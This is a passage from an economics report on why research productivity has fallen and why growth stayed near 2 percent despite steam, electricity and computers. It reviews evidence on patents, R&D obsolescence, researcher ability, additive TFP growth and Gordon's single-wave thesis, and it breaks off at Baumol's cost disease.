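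Bloom and colleagues' case studies are more direct evidence against the models, since corn was still one crop in 2009 and each gain in its yield took more research than in 1969. They also found that research productivity fell quickly at listed companies, which can move their researchers to new product lines. This weakens the objection that corn and computer chips are mature products, and that research may yield less and less on old lines while new ones keep opening. New products have probably absorbed some of the extra researchers, but probably not most of them.

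### Patents per research dollar

For research to raise output, a company has to find an idea and then profit from it. Bloom and colleagues mostly observe only the end result. An article in the magazine Asterisk (2025) gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seed that farmers do not buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and research productivity would appear to fall, although the breeders had succeeded.

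Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured the two steps separately, using patents as a proxy for ideas. They matched American patents to Census records of private companies with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Research spending in these records roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, so the original puzzle appears in their data. They then tested four possible meanings of "harder to find".

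| Possible meaning | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A research dollar yields fewer patents on average | Patents per dollar rose by about half between 1977–81 and 2012–16 |
| A company that raises its research spending gains fewer extra patents | The elasticity of patents to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48 |
| All companies get fewer patents from the same research | Clear decline in 2 of 18 sets of estimates |
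| A company's new patents add less to its growth | Patent growth 10 points faster went with growth in sales per worker 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17 |

The elasticity is the percentage rise in a company's patents associated with a 1 percent rise in its research. At 0.26, a company that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.5 percent more patents, and at 0.48, about 4.6 percent more. These estimates come from comparing each company with itself at other times, so lasting differences in how good companies are at research do not affect them.

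To check whether patents had become more trivial, Fort and colleagues repeated the tests with citations by other companies and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Both measures also rose relative to research spending. Among publicly traded companies, however, ordinary patents per research dollar fell. Economists have often relied on data from such companies, which account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share has also shrunk, from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s. In data on publicly traded manufacturers alone, a shift of invention to other companies could easily look like a decline in invention.

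These results are less damaging to Jones's theory than they look. In his equation, the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the total stock of ideas, which is the same for every company. Any increase in difficulty should therefore appear in the third test, which looks for changes common to all companies. Two measures clearly decline in that test, including the most direct one, patents granted relative to research spending. Even a flat result would not support Romer's theory. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock of ideas, Romer's equation implies that patents per researcher rise in proportion to the stock. A flat result would instead put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at about 1. That is well below Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 3 for the whole economy, but it would still mean that steady growth needs ever more researchers.

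Fort and colleagues concede a related point, that their elasticities predict more patents, not faster growth in the stock of patents. A company with 100 patents that obtains 10 more in a year increases its stock by 10 percent. If it later has 400 and obtains 20 more in a year, it is inventing twice as much per year, but its stock grows by only 5 percent. They add that the national stock of patents has nevertheless grown faster over the period, with large swings. So if patents are a fair measure of ideas, the second step, from ideas to growth, needs explaining.

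The second step still seems to work inside individual companies. Growth in patents predicts between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth at patenting companies in every five-year period, and about 27 percent of their total growth over four decades. The weakness is in the growth that neither patents nor changes in employment explain, which was 8 percentage points in 2002–07, −3 in 2007–12 and −1 in 2012–17.

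Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be learning less from each other's ideas. Companies with more than 10,000 employees produced 59 percent of breakthroughs in the 1990s and about 70 percent in the 2010s, and they may be better at keeping rivals out. Part of the gap could be an artefact of the data, which cover only sales by American establishments, while many companies now design products at home and make them abroad. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, adds slower workforce growth and lobbying by large incumbents as possible causes. Asterisk emphasises work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that less productive companies had gained market share from more productive ones.

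The patent data don't establish any of these explanations. The unexplained growth is a remainder, like TFP, and it would also fall if the common stock of useful knowledge had begun to contribute less. Patents also miss some ideas, such as inventions that companies keep secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. The stable link between patents and company growth eases this concern somewhat, but a company can also grow by taking customers from a competitor, which adds little to national output.

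### Private returns and rivals' losses

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) gives a central role to companies taking customers from competitors. It covers American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, using about 670,000 yearly records of individual plants, and measures productivity directly instead of counting patents. In 1977–91, doubling a company's research spending was associated with about 0.7 percent higher TFP at its plants a year later. By 2008–18 the figure was 1.3 percent. Estimates that use changes in tax credits to predict research spending give almost the same result, which makes it less likely that the link arises simply because successful companies choose to spend more on research.

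On conventional assumptions, the extra revenue from another dollar of accumulated research also rose, from about 9 cents a year to 23. This is odd because companies should do more research when the return is high, until the return falls to the cost. The annual cost of holding research capital is roughly the interest rate plus the rate at which research loses its commercial value. Interest rates fell and tax breaks became more generous, so Ando and colleagues conclude by elimination that research must be losing its value faster.

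They call this loss of value obsolescence. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon faced more than 18 competitors. In 1983 one of them, Lotus, introduced the spreadsheet that replaced it. Ando and colleagues estimate the rate of obsolescence from how much companies cut their own research when rivals increase theirs. Their estimate rises from 12 percent a year to 32 percent. At the earlier rate an invention loses half its value to its owner in about five years, and at the later rate in less than two.

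Obsolescence could explain why research pays individual companies well but adds little to national growth. If a company's gain is mostly its competitor's loss, both can be right to spend heavily on research that produces little overall. Ando and colleagues suggest that the return after obsolescence may not have risen at all, but this depends on the obsolescence rate used in the calculation. With the rate fixed at 20 percent, the return before obsolescence rises by 20 percentage points, close to the 19-point rise in estimated obsolescence. With a separate estimated rate for each period, it rises from about 7 or 8 percent to about 50 percent, far more than obsolescence can explain. The estimates also have large margins of error.

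A more basic problem is that an idea can lose its value to its owner but keep its value to everyone else. VisiCalc lost its customers to Lotus, but the spreadsheet survived and users got a better one. If better products replace old ones more often, productivity should rise faster, unless each replacement is a smaller improvement than before, which is nearly the same as saying that good ideas have become harder to find. Ando and colleagues argue in a companion paper that faster obsolescence can temporarily lower national growth even if research productivity is unchanged, but the factory data do not show this.

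*The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same sector. Manufacturing output per hour grew by about 3.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly grew at all from 2010 to 2022, although research spending rose relative to sales and employment. The paper divides the years into four-year periods and estimates how much an industry's research raised its productivity in the next period, given its current productivity. The estimated effect is a third to a half smaller for 1987–2022 than for 1987–2006. The effect in the later years alone was presumably weaker still, since adding them lowers the average, but there are too few of them to estimate it separately.

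The two papers could both be right, because Ando and colleagues look at a company's own plants while Lashkari and Pearce look at whole industries. Sales that one company takes from another cancel out within an industry. If more research is going into competition for the same customers, returns should therefore rise for companies and fall for industries. But this does not fully reconcile the papers, because Lashkari and Pearce also find a fall at individual companies in some of their estimates. In one, the effect drops from 0.103 to 0.066. The fall is less clear once they allow for changes that affected all companies at the same time. They also measure research only at publicly traded companies, which Fort and colleagues' findings suggest are increasingly unrepresentative.

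Lashkari and Pearce also found that the slowdown affected large and small companies, in both fast-growing and slow-growing industries. The most productive companies in each industry kept improving, but they employed too few people to have much effect on overall productivity. Lashkari and Pearce take this as evidence against the view that a few leaders are pulling away from everyone else. It could also support the argument that markets are at fault because they don't let productive companies grow large enough. The timing of the slowdown fits Jones's theory poorly, since a constant β makes research less productive gradually, while manufacturing productivity stalled within a few years.

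### Less able researchers

An expanding profession may have to recruit people who are less suited to it. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, as their share of the labour force tripled. Nobody measured researchers' ability in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings and a model of how people choose careers.

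Part of the evidence comes from people who change jobs. Researchers who leave for other graduate work earn less, on average, than those who stay, while graduates who move into research earn more than those who remain outside it. If the people who switch were close to the borderline, then borderline researchers are weaker than typical ones, and expanding the profession lowers average ability. Ekerdt and Wu also observe that earnings became more unequal among researchers and other graduates as more people went to college, which fits a widening range of ability. They attribute most of the decline in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who become researchers fell, which slightly raised the average.

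If ability did fall by half, a count of researchers overstates the growth of research effort. A fall of 49 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. Subtracting that from the 4.2 percent annual growth in researchers that Fernald and Jones used leaves 3 percent, and raises the returns to research, r, from 0.38 to about 0.53. With the higher r, long-run growth would be about 40 percent higher for a given rate of population growth. Ekerdt and Wu, who use a different measure of research, estimate 85 percent. The effect on forecasts is large because the decline in ability should stop when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a high β is permanent.

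The correction still leaves much of the fall in research productivity unexplained. In a later version, with data to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the fall to selection. A correction of 1.2 percentage points would reduce the annual fall on Bloom and colleagues' measure from 5.1 percent to just under 4 percent. Bloom and colleagues got a reduction of about the same size when they allowed for less exceptional graduates.

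The 49 percent figure is also uncertain. People who leave research may earn less because the move wasted years of specialised experience, rather than because they have low ability. The model also holds the distribution of talent fixed from 1960 to 2017, although declining discrimination should have raised the average ability of recruits. But Benjamin Jones (2009) found that inventors make their first invention later in life and work in larger teams as knowledge accumulates, because there is more to learn before adding to it. This suggests that even equally able researchers now achieve less. The growing burden of learning may answer Nintil's question about why new ideas take more effort, and it would persist after the profession stopped expanding.

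### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

These arguments all rest on the assumption that constant percentage growth is normal and a slowdown needs explaining. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues instead that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total gets larger.

Suppose TFP was 1 in 1947 and has risen by 0.025 every year since. Growth was 2.5 percent at the start. By 1987 TFP had doubled to 2, so the same increase was only 1.25 percent, and by 2007 it was 1 percent. After t years:

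growth rate of TFP = 0.025 / (1 + 0.025t)

This simple rule fits the American record since the Second World War well. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to TFP data for 1947–83 and extended both to 2019. The exponential curve ended up far above actual TFP, while the straight line stayed close to it. Measured against the straight line, productivity did not slow down.

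Their formal test used data back to 1890 to compare a constant-amount model, in which TFP grows by a similar amount each year, with an exponential model, in which it grows by a similar percentage. Both models allowed the rate to drift over time. For each year, they used the record up to that year to forecast TFP ten years ahead with both models, and scored each model by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. They began with 90 percent of the weight on the exponential model and shifted weight towards whichever model was forecasting better. The weights hardly moved until about the 1970s, after which nearly all the weight went to the constant-amount model. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the constant-amount model's.

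The test has a weakness, because its result also depends on the size of the random shocks built into each model. In the additive model, a typical shock is a fixed amount, equal to 7 percent of TFP in 1890 but less than 1 percent once TFP has risen eightfold. In the exponential model, it is always about 3 percent of TFP. If the economy became more stable after the war, the additive model would score well for its narrow range of forecasts even if it were wrong about growth. A comment in the online thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* relays a similar criticism of Philippon's 2022 paper, along with a claim that exponential curves fit better over longer periods. Jones and colleagues partly address the problem of shock size by comparing only the central forecasts, and the additive model still does better.

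The longer record is harder to reconcile with the additive model because the annual increase in TFP has not stayed constant. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the increase was about 0.02 before the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Philippon finds earlier changes in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve. Whether growth is additive therefore depends partly on whether one regards the steeper slopes as rare accidents or as part of the normal process, and three changes are too few to settle the question.

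If no further change comes, growth will keep falling towards zero, although incomes will keep rising. The rule above gives TFP growth of about 0.8 percent a year today and 0.6 percent in fifty years. With the investment that better technology attracts, output per hour would grow by about 1.3 percent a year today and a little under 1 percent in fifty years. The long-run average of 2 percent would combine fast growth after the break around 1930 with slower growth before and since.

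Even if TFP growth is additive, the fall in research productivity still needs explaining. If TFP rose by the same amount each year while research effort rose 23-fold, the TFP gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 23, compared with 41 on Bloom and colleagues' percentage measure.

### If research effort suddenly multiplied

These readings differ most in what they imply would happen if research effort rose tenfold and then continued to grow at its old rate. With Fernald and Jones's numbers, a β of about 2.6 and no duplication of effort, technology growth would jump from 1.6 to 16 percent a year, then fall to about 4 percent after ten years and 2.6 percent after twenty as the easier ideas ran out. The level of technology would eventually be about 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been. Delays in experiments or shortages of computing power would make the initial jump smaller.

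If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the result depends on who does the extra research. With an r of 0.53, extra researchers as able as the present ones would eventually raise technology about 3.4-fold. Recruiting the extra researchers from the existing workforce would lower average ability again and reduce that gain. The product-line models predict a permanent tenfold rise in growth if the number of products continues to follow population. But these models fit the twentieth century only if the number of products grew about as fast as the number of researchers. In that case, growth would return to its old rate once enough new products had appeared.

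Fort and colleagues' estimates imply that a company that increases its research tenfold would produce about three times as many patents. Economic Innovation Group infers that millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom, because whatever is holding back growth across all companies would remain. But the extra ideas would still add to growth, though the drag would reduce the total, because the link between patents and growth inside companies has not weakened. Ando and colleagues' account implies a different loss, because if every company did ten times as much research, each would also make its rivals' products obsolete sooner. The additive model does not include research effort, so a tenfold increase would matter only if it raised the amount added each year, as something did around 1930. The percentage growth rate would then start to fall again.

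The appropriate policy also differs. If ideas are scarce, growth needs more researchers, better tools for them, or machines that can do the research. If ideas are plentiful but spread poorly, making it easier for new companies to enter markets and for productive ones to expand would help more. If much research only moves customers between rivals, subsidizing work that other companies can build on would do more good than subsidizing research in general. A large rise in research would help distinguish these cases, because useful inventions per researcher should fall quickly if ideas are scarce, whereas if markets are the obstacle, inventions per researcher should hold steady while more and more of them go unused.

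## Why steam, electricity and computers did not lift the growth rate for good

Useful inventions can take decades to affect output, even when markets work well. Economic historians use this delay to explain part of why growth stayed steady. In their account, each general-purpose technology began as a tiny part of the economy, spread slowly, and had little left to add by the time the next one took hold.

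A general-purpose technology raises income permanently but raises the growth rate only while it is spreading and improving. Suppose one makes the economy 20 percent more productive over fifty years. It adds about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterward. If another of the same size starts every 25 years, two are always spreading at once, and together they add a steady 0.73 points. Growth rises for good only if new technologies arrive more often or have larger effects.

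### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). Such a technology is widely used, is open to improvement, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. They call this last property "innovational complementarity". For example, a better electric motor makes it worth designing new machine tools, and better machine tools increase the demand for better motors.

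This feedback can drive growth for decades, but it also causes delay. The motor maker receives only part of the benefit from a better motor, since the toolmaker and its customers get the rest. The toolmaker likewise shares the benefit of a better tool with the motor maker. If the two deal only as buyer and seller, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude, both will innovate "too little, too late". Each also has trouble predicting what the other will invent. The definition of a general-purpose technology does not require a large effect on national growth, since a technology can have many uses and still account for a small share of costs.

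### Why the gains come late

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models a new general-purpose technology that is of little use until other inventors have developed enough equipment and methods to go with it. In the first phase, output and productivity grow slowly or fall, because people are developing these inputs while production still relies on the old technology. Growth is faster in the second phase. In a later version, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), industries adopt the technology one after another, so the economy goes through a series of these two-phase cycles before a spell of sustained growth.

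Statistics can exaggerate the delay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that new technologies need large investments in things like redesigned procedures and retraining, which statisticians often fail to count. They call this effect the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips before it climbs (Wladawsky-Berger 2019, *The economic impact of historically transformative technologies*).

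Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a day. It assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around a new machine, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5 percent, although those five workers are producing something valuable. When they return to production, the company makes 105 units, and measured productivity jumps by more than 10 percent. Over the whole period, the gain is 5 percent whether or not the redesign is counted as output. The J-curve can therefore explain why a technology seems disappointing at first, but not why growth stayed near 2 percent for 150 years, because the uncounted investment should eventually show up as output.

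### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added to British growth between 1760 and 1910. In 1830 steam supplied 160,000 horsepower, only as much as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. The early engines burned too much coal to replace water power in many uses. High-pressure engines burned far less but needed better boilers, so they did not become economical for textile mills until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

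Crafts's estimate for 1870 to 1910 shows why steam's effect on growth was small. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices, or 1.7 percent a year. British engines supplied 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that saving added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Companies also installed more engines, which raised steam horsepower per worker by 3.9 percent a year. Income from steam engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so the extra engines added 2.2 percent of 3.9, or about 0.09 points a year. Steam's total contribution was 0.14 points a year.

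An input that gets cheaper generally adds to growth by roughly its share of costs multiplied by the rate at which its price falls. A technology that accounts for 2 percent of the economy's costs and gets 20 percent cheaper every year adds 0.4 percentage points to growth. To add 2 points, it would need to account for 10 percent of costs and keep getting cheaper at that rate.

Railways, which at first depended entirely on steam, had a larger effect than factory engines until 1870. With railways included, steam's contribution to growth peaked at 0.38 percentage points a year in 1850–70. Crafts's figures imply that British output per worker grew by about 1.15 percent a year in 1831–73, so steam at its peak accounted for only about a third of growth. The published version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

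These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks they were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had grown up around canals. Later spillovers may have been larger, since the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and made larger factories practical. Including them would raise the peak but make the delay look longer.

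Steam provides little evidence that growth slows between one technology and the next, although some economists had blamed a slowdown in late Victorian Britain on steam running out before electricity was ready. Steam's total contribution to growth fell by only 0.17 percentage points after 1870, mainly because the railways had stopped expanding quickly, and the contribution of factory engines was still rising.

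### Electric motors in American factories

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity gave American growth its largest boost about forty years later. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1991 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an early electric generator.

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor (unit drive). Managers could then place machines in the order of the work and move materials more easily. Factories no longer needed several storeys or heavy frames to hold up the shafts, so they cost less to build. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker,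 Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) takes this list of advantages from Warren Devine's 1983 history of factory power.

David tested the effect by asking whether productivity growth had accelerated most in the industries that added electric motors fastest. Bakker and colleagues repeated the test with more industries and better measures of workers' education. They also found a link in the 1920s, though a weaker one than David's, and none in the 1930s. They put the resulting spillovers at 0.16 percentage points of national TFP growth a year in the 1920s. Productivity gains in the electrical industries themselves added 0.07 points. Electricity therefore accounted for 0.23 points out of total TFP growth of 1.63 percent, or about a seventh, in the decade when its effect was greatest. (This leaves out the benefit of having more electrical equipment per worker, which growth accounting credits to capital.)

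### Information technology

Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001) argues in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the contribution of computers was already fairly large before 1995. The table's estimates for information technology, by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, cover computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

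| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.02 or less |
| | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.38 (the peak) |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.23 (TFP only) |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

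Information technology was already adding more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever had. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements, while nobody did so for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points, which is too little to change the ranking. Computers also improved far faster than steam engines ever did. In 1996–2001, information technology added 1.79 points to growth. The industries making it contributed 0.77 of those points with only 2.5 percent of business output, which implies that their productivity was rising by about 31 percent a year. The rest came from companies installing more of the equipment.

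So a spectacular technology can add more than a few tenths of a point, at least for a while. Later estimates by David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution at 1.50 points for 1995–2004, according to an earlier version of Bakker and colleagues' paper, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015). But the boom did not last. Productivity gains in the industries making the equipment added an average of 0.43 points a year over 1974–2012, little more than half of what they added in the late 1990s. The share of income going to computers also began to fall as they got cheaper, for reasons explained later in this report.

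### Many technologies at once

Growth might be steady because no single technology matters very much. In 1998, Arnold Harberger contrasted "yeast" growth, in which a common cause raises productivity evenly across the economy, with "mushroom" growth, in which gains appear in unrelated places for many different reasons. He favoured the mushroom view and argued that a modest fraction of industries produces all of the net gain in any period, gains and losses elsewhere cancel out, and the leading industries keep changing. He associated the 1920s with cars and rubber tyres, the 1930s with refrigerators and the 1940s with pharmaceuticals.

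Bakker and colleagues tested this picture on 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. An industry's rank in TFP growth in one decade poorly predicted its rank in the next, with correlations of 0.4, 0.0 and 0.2. Entertainment, electric utilities and transport equipment improved fastest over the whole period, but wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming contributed the most to national growth because they were much larger. Trade made the largest contribution, although it ranked only 24th in TFP growth.

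Very uneven progress across industries can average out to fairly steady national growth. If 38 industries of equal size had unrelated growth rates, and each rate typically differed from its long-run average by 3 percentage points in a given decade, the national rate would typically differ from its own average by only about half a point. Real industries vary in size and their growth rates partly move together, so averaging smooths national growth less than this.

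But averaging cannot explain why growth shows no trend. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If ideas had remained as easy to find, inventors should have produced more new technologies each decade, or more important ones, and average growth should have risen. The historians' account is therefore incomplete without something like Jones's theory that ideas become harder to find, or the weaker link between ideas and output that Fort and colleagues describe.

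TFP growth also varied from decade to decade. Bakker and colleagues' estimates imply growth of about 0.9 percent a year in 1899–1909. The rate was 1.63 percent in the 1920s and 1.86 percent in 1929–41, and it reached 2.21 percent in 1960–73, according to official figures on a similar basis. A rise of that size over six decades is hard to explain by chance variation among many small technologies.

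A single technology can also produce both of Harberger's patterns, depending on what one measures. In the late 1990s, the productivity gains from making computers came from a few industries, but companies in nearly every industry bought them. *Of Yeast and Mushrooms* (Inklaar, 2007) found that this investment was fairly balanced across industries in seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003. *Yeasty vs. mushroom-like patterns of hyper-integrated productivity growth* (Wirkierman, 2014) measured the labour needed to make each final product, including suppliers' labour. Products that accounted for 62 percent of American employment added to productivity growth in 1995–2000, and that share rose to 98 percent in 2000–05. This roughly fits a technology that starts in a few places and then spreads, although ten years of data could also reflect the business cycle.

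### A world without the new technology

A new technology might also have prevented a slowdown. In that case, comparing growth before and after its arrival misses most of its effect, and the right comparison is with what growth would have been without it.

Oliner and Sichel's figures are the best evidence that computers raised growth after its older sources had weakened. Output per hour in American business grew by 1.36 percent a year in 1974–90, 1.54 percent in 1991–95 and 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. Subtracting the contribution of information technology leaves 0.68, 0.67 and 0.64 percent. In the decades after the Second World War, with very few computers, output per hour in the whole economy grew by 2.77 percent a year. If the older sources of growth had kept up that pace, the computer boom would have pushed growth above 4 percent.

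This subtraction probably exaggerates how badly the economy would have done without computers. Crafts warns that growth accounting measures what a technology contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Companies that could not buy computers would have bought other equipment, and some inventors would have worked on other things. The figures offer weak evidence of this, since the contribution of other kinds of capital fell from 0.36 points a year in 1974–90 to 0.06 in 1991–95, while that of computers and related equipment rose slightly.

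A general-purpose technology usually replaces something that already works fairly well, and only the improvement adds to growth. Without steam, British mill owners would have built more water wheels and merchants would have dug more canals. In the United States, water power stayed competitive, and steam engines did not supply more power than water until the 1860s.

The two explanations are compatible. Many small technologies can smooth the growth rate while a few large ones replace the growth that earlier ones no longer provide. But the second explanation holds only if the older sources of growth had weakened, and the American figures show this much more clearly after 1973 than at any earlier date.

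### Gordon's single wave

Robert Gordon argues that growth was not steady in any sense that matters, because the inventions of the late nineteenth century produced one great wave of progress that a 150-year average hides. *Is US economic growth over?* (Gordon, 2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, with its main inventions between 1750 and 1830, brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing, all between 1870 and 1900. The third began with computers around 1960.

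Gordon considers the inventions of 1870–1900 by far the most important because they changed almost every part of daily life. In 1885 a typical North Carolina housewife, without running water, walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water. Later inventions such as air conditioning, home appliances and motorways built on these breakthroughs, which took about a hundred years to have their full effect. By 1970 most of that effect had been achieved, and growth slowed.

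Many of these improvements could happen only once, however clever inventors remain. Travel sped up from the pace of horses and sailing ships to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and has not become faster since. Once a house can be kept at a comfortable temperature, better heating and cooling cannot make it more comfortable. A country where most people have already moved from farms to cities cannot repeat that shift.

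Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, supports this with growth accounting. Output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in the 30 years before or the 44 years after. Education and extra capital contributed about the same amount in all three periods, so TFP accounted for nearly all of the difference. Gordon's estimates, as Bakker and colleagues report them, put TFP growth at 1.89 percent a year in the middle period, compared with 0.46 percent before it and 0.64 percent after it. Gordon adds that growth in the middle period would look even faster if it included benefits missing from GDP, such as the fall in infant deaths from more than a fifth of births to under 1 percent.

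Gordon argues that computers brought large gains in the narrow area of entertainment, communication and information processing. Progress in food, clothing, housing and transport slowed after 1970. Offices replaced paper and typewriters with networked computers, shops adopted barcode scanners, and banks installed cash machines. These changes were complete by about 2005, and the way people worked changed little over the next decade.

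Critics replied that nobody can predict future inventions. Gordon answered with five sets of predictions, made between 1863 and 1949, that correctly described many of the important inventions of the following 50 to 100 years. But he picked these predictions after the fact. Judging how reliable such forecasts are would also require counting the ones that failed and the inventions nobody predicted.

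Gordon's wave is real, at least in productivity, but his chart of frontier growth exaggerates how steep it was. The chart follows Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. British growth was only a little over 1 percent a year by 1906, so part of the rise comes from switching to a faster-growing country. In American data alone, output per hour was already growing by 1.92 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. The later increase to 2.82 percent was large, but less than a percentage point.

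Gordon's explanation of the wave is less secure. Bakker and colleagues found that the industries he links to the great inventions produced about 38 percent of TFP growth in 1899–1941. Leaving out wholesale and retail trade, which used cars and telephones but did not invent them, lowers the share to 21 percent. Adding estimated spillovers to the broader count raises it to 50 percent in the 1920s and 56 percent in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions did not dominate growth. That seems too strong, since on their most generous count a few related groups of inventions produced over half of TFP growth. Their data also end in 1941, thirty years before Gordon's wave does.

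### The revival of 1995–2004 and growth since

The faster growth around 2000 is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single wave. Gordon treats it as a one-time gain from the internet, and its rapid end supports him. But he leaves those years out when he forecasts growth in output per hour for 2015–40. He takes the average for 1970–94 and 2004–15, which is 1.38 percent a year, and subtracts 0.18 points for slower progress in education to get 1.20 percent. Including 1994–2004, when output per hour grew by 2.26 percent a year, would have raised the forecast to about 1.4 percent a year. If new technologies tend to bring bursts of growth, a forecast should allow for some chance of another.

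So far, growth has exceeded Gordon's forecast of 1.20 percent a year, with output per hour in nonfarm business rising by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019. The forecast covers the whole economy, where measured productivity usually grows more slowly, but subtracting half a percentage point still leaves growth well above 1.20 percent. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) put growth in output per hour at only 0.97 percent a year in 2006–16, which now looks like a temporary slowdown.

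Even after the recovery, TFP growth remains below its mid-century rate. TFP in private nonfarm business grew by 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25, less than half the 2.21 percent that official figures show for the private economy in 1960–73. Gordon was right that productivity growth rose and then fell, though probably not about how far it would fall.

### Which delays depended on people

Some of these delays came from the limits of human inventors. Crafts attributes steam's eighty-year lag mainly to how long people took to understand what steam could do when science was primitive. Engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines after 1850, once the theory of heat had explained why they were efficient. People also had to work out new factory layouts for electricity, and write software and redesign office work for computers. Machines that could do this kind of research might shorten such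 delays considerably.

Other delays came from the people who had to adopt the technology. Between the wars, German and British manufacturers could get much the same machinery as American ones, and they used similar techniques in industries such as chemicals and machine tools. Yet German output per hour in manufacturing fell from 60 percent of the American level in 1909 to 45 percent in 1936. Bakker and colleagues report that inefficient use of technology accounted for slightly over half of the gap in 1936. They credit the American lead partly to a better-educated workforce and partly to competition that forced weak companies to improve or close. Better research alone would not have changed how German cartels behaved. American manufacturers were also more willing to scrap old machines.

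Building the equipment also takes time, though sometimes less than expected. Britain's first major railway scheme opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railway capital was worth 30 percent of GDP. Investors could build so quickly because the technology worked and they expected it to be profitable.

The small cost share of a new technology has little to do with who invents it. An engine designed by a machine would still have added to growth only its share of costs multiplied by the fall in its price. The one-time gains Gordon describes would also remain one-time, because a room that is already comfortable can't be made much more comfortable, whoever the inventor is.

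Faster adoption alone would not raise growth for long either. If the technologies in the example, which each add 20 percent to productivity and arrive every 25 years, spread in 25 years instead of 50, their contribution to growth would rise temporarily as those already being adopted finished spreading sooner. It would then return to 0.73 points a year, because a new technology would still arrive only every 25 years. If inventors also produced one every 12 or 13 years, the contribution would double and stay at that level.

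## Reallocation toward industries that improve slowly

A technology can transform an industry and still lose influence on national growth, because the industry's products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Spending and workers then move to industries where productivity rises slowly. William Baumol, who had been studying the finances of the performing arts, built a theory of growth on this shift in the 1960s. Economists call the result cost disease.

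### Baumol's two sectors

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) models the economy as two sectors whose only input is labour. Output per hour grows at a constant rate in the progressive sector and does not grow in the stagnant one. Baumol attributed the difference to the nature of the work. People who buy an air conditioner do not care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. A half-hour performance by a quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to reducing that time.

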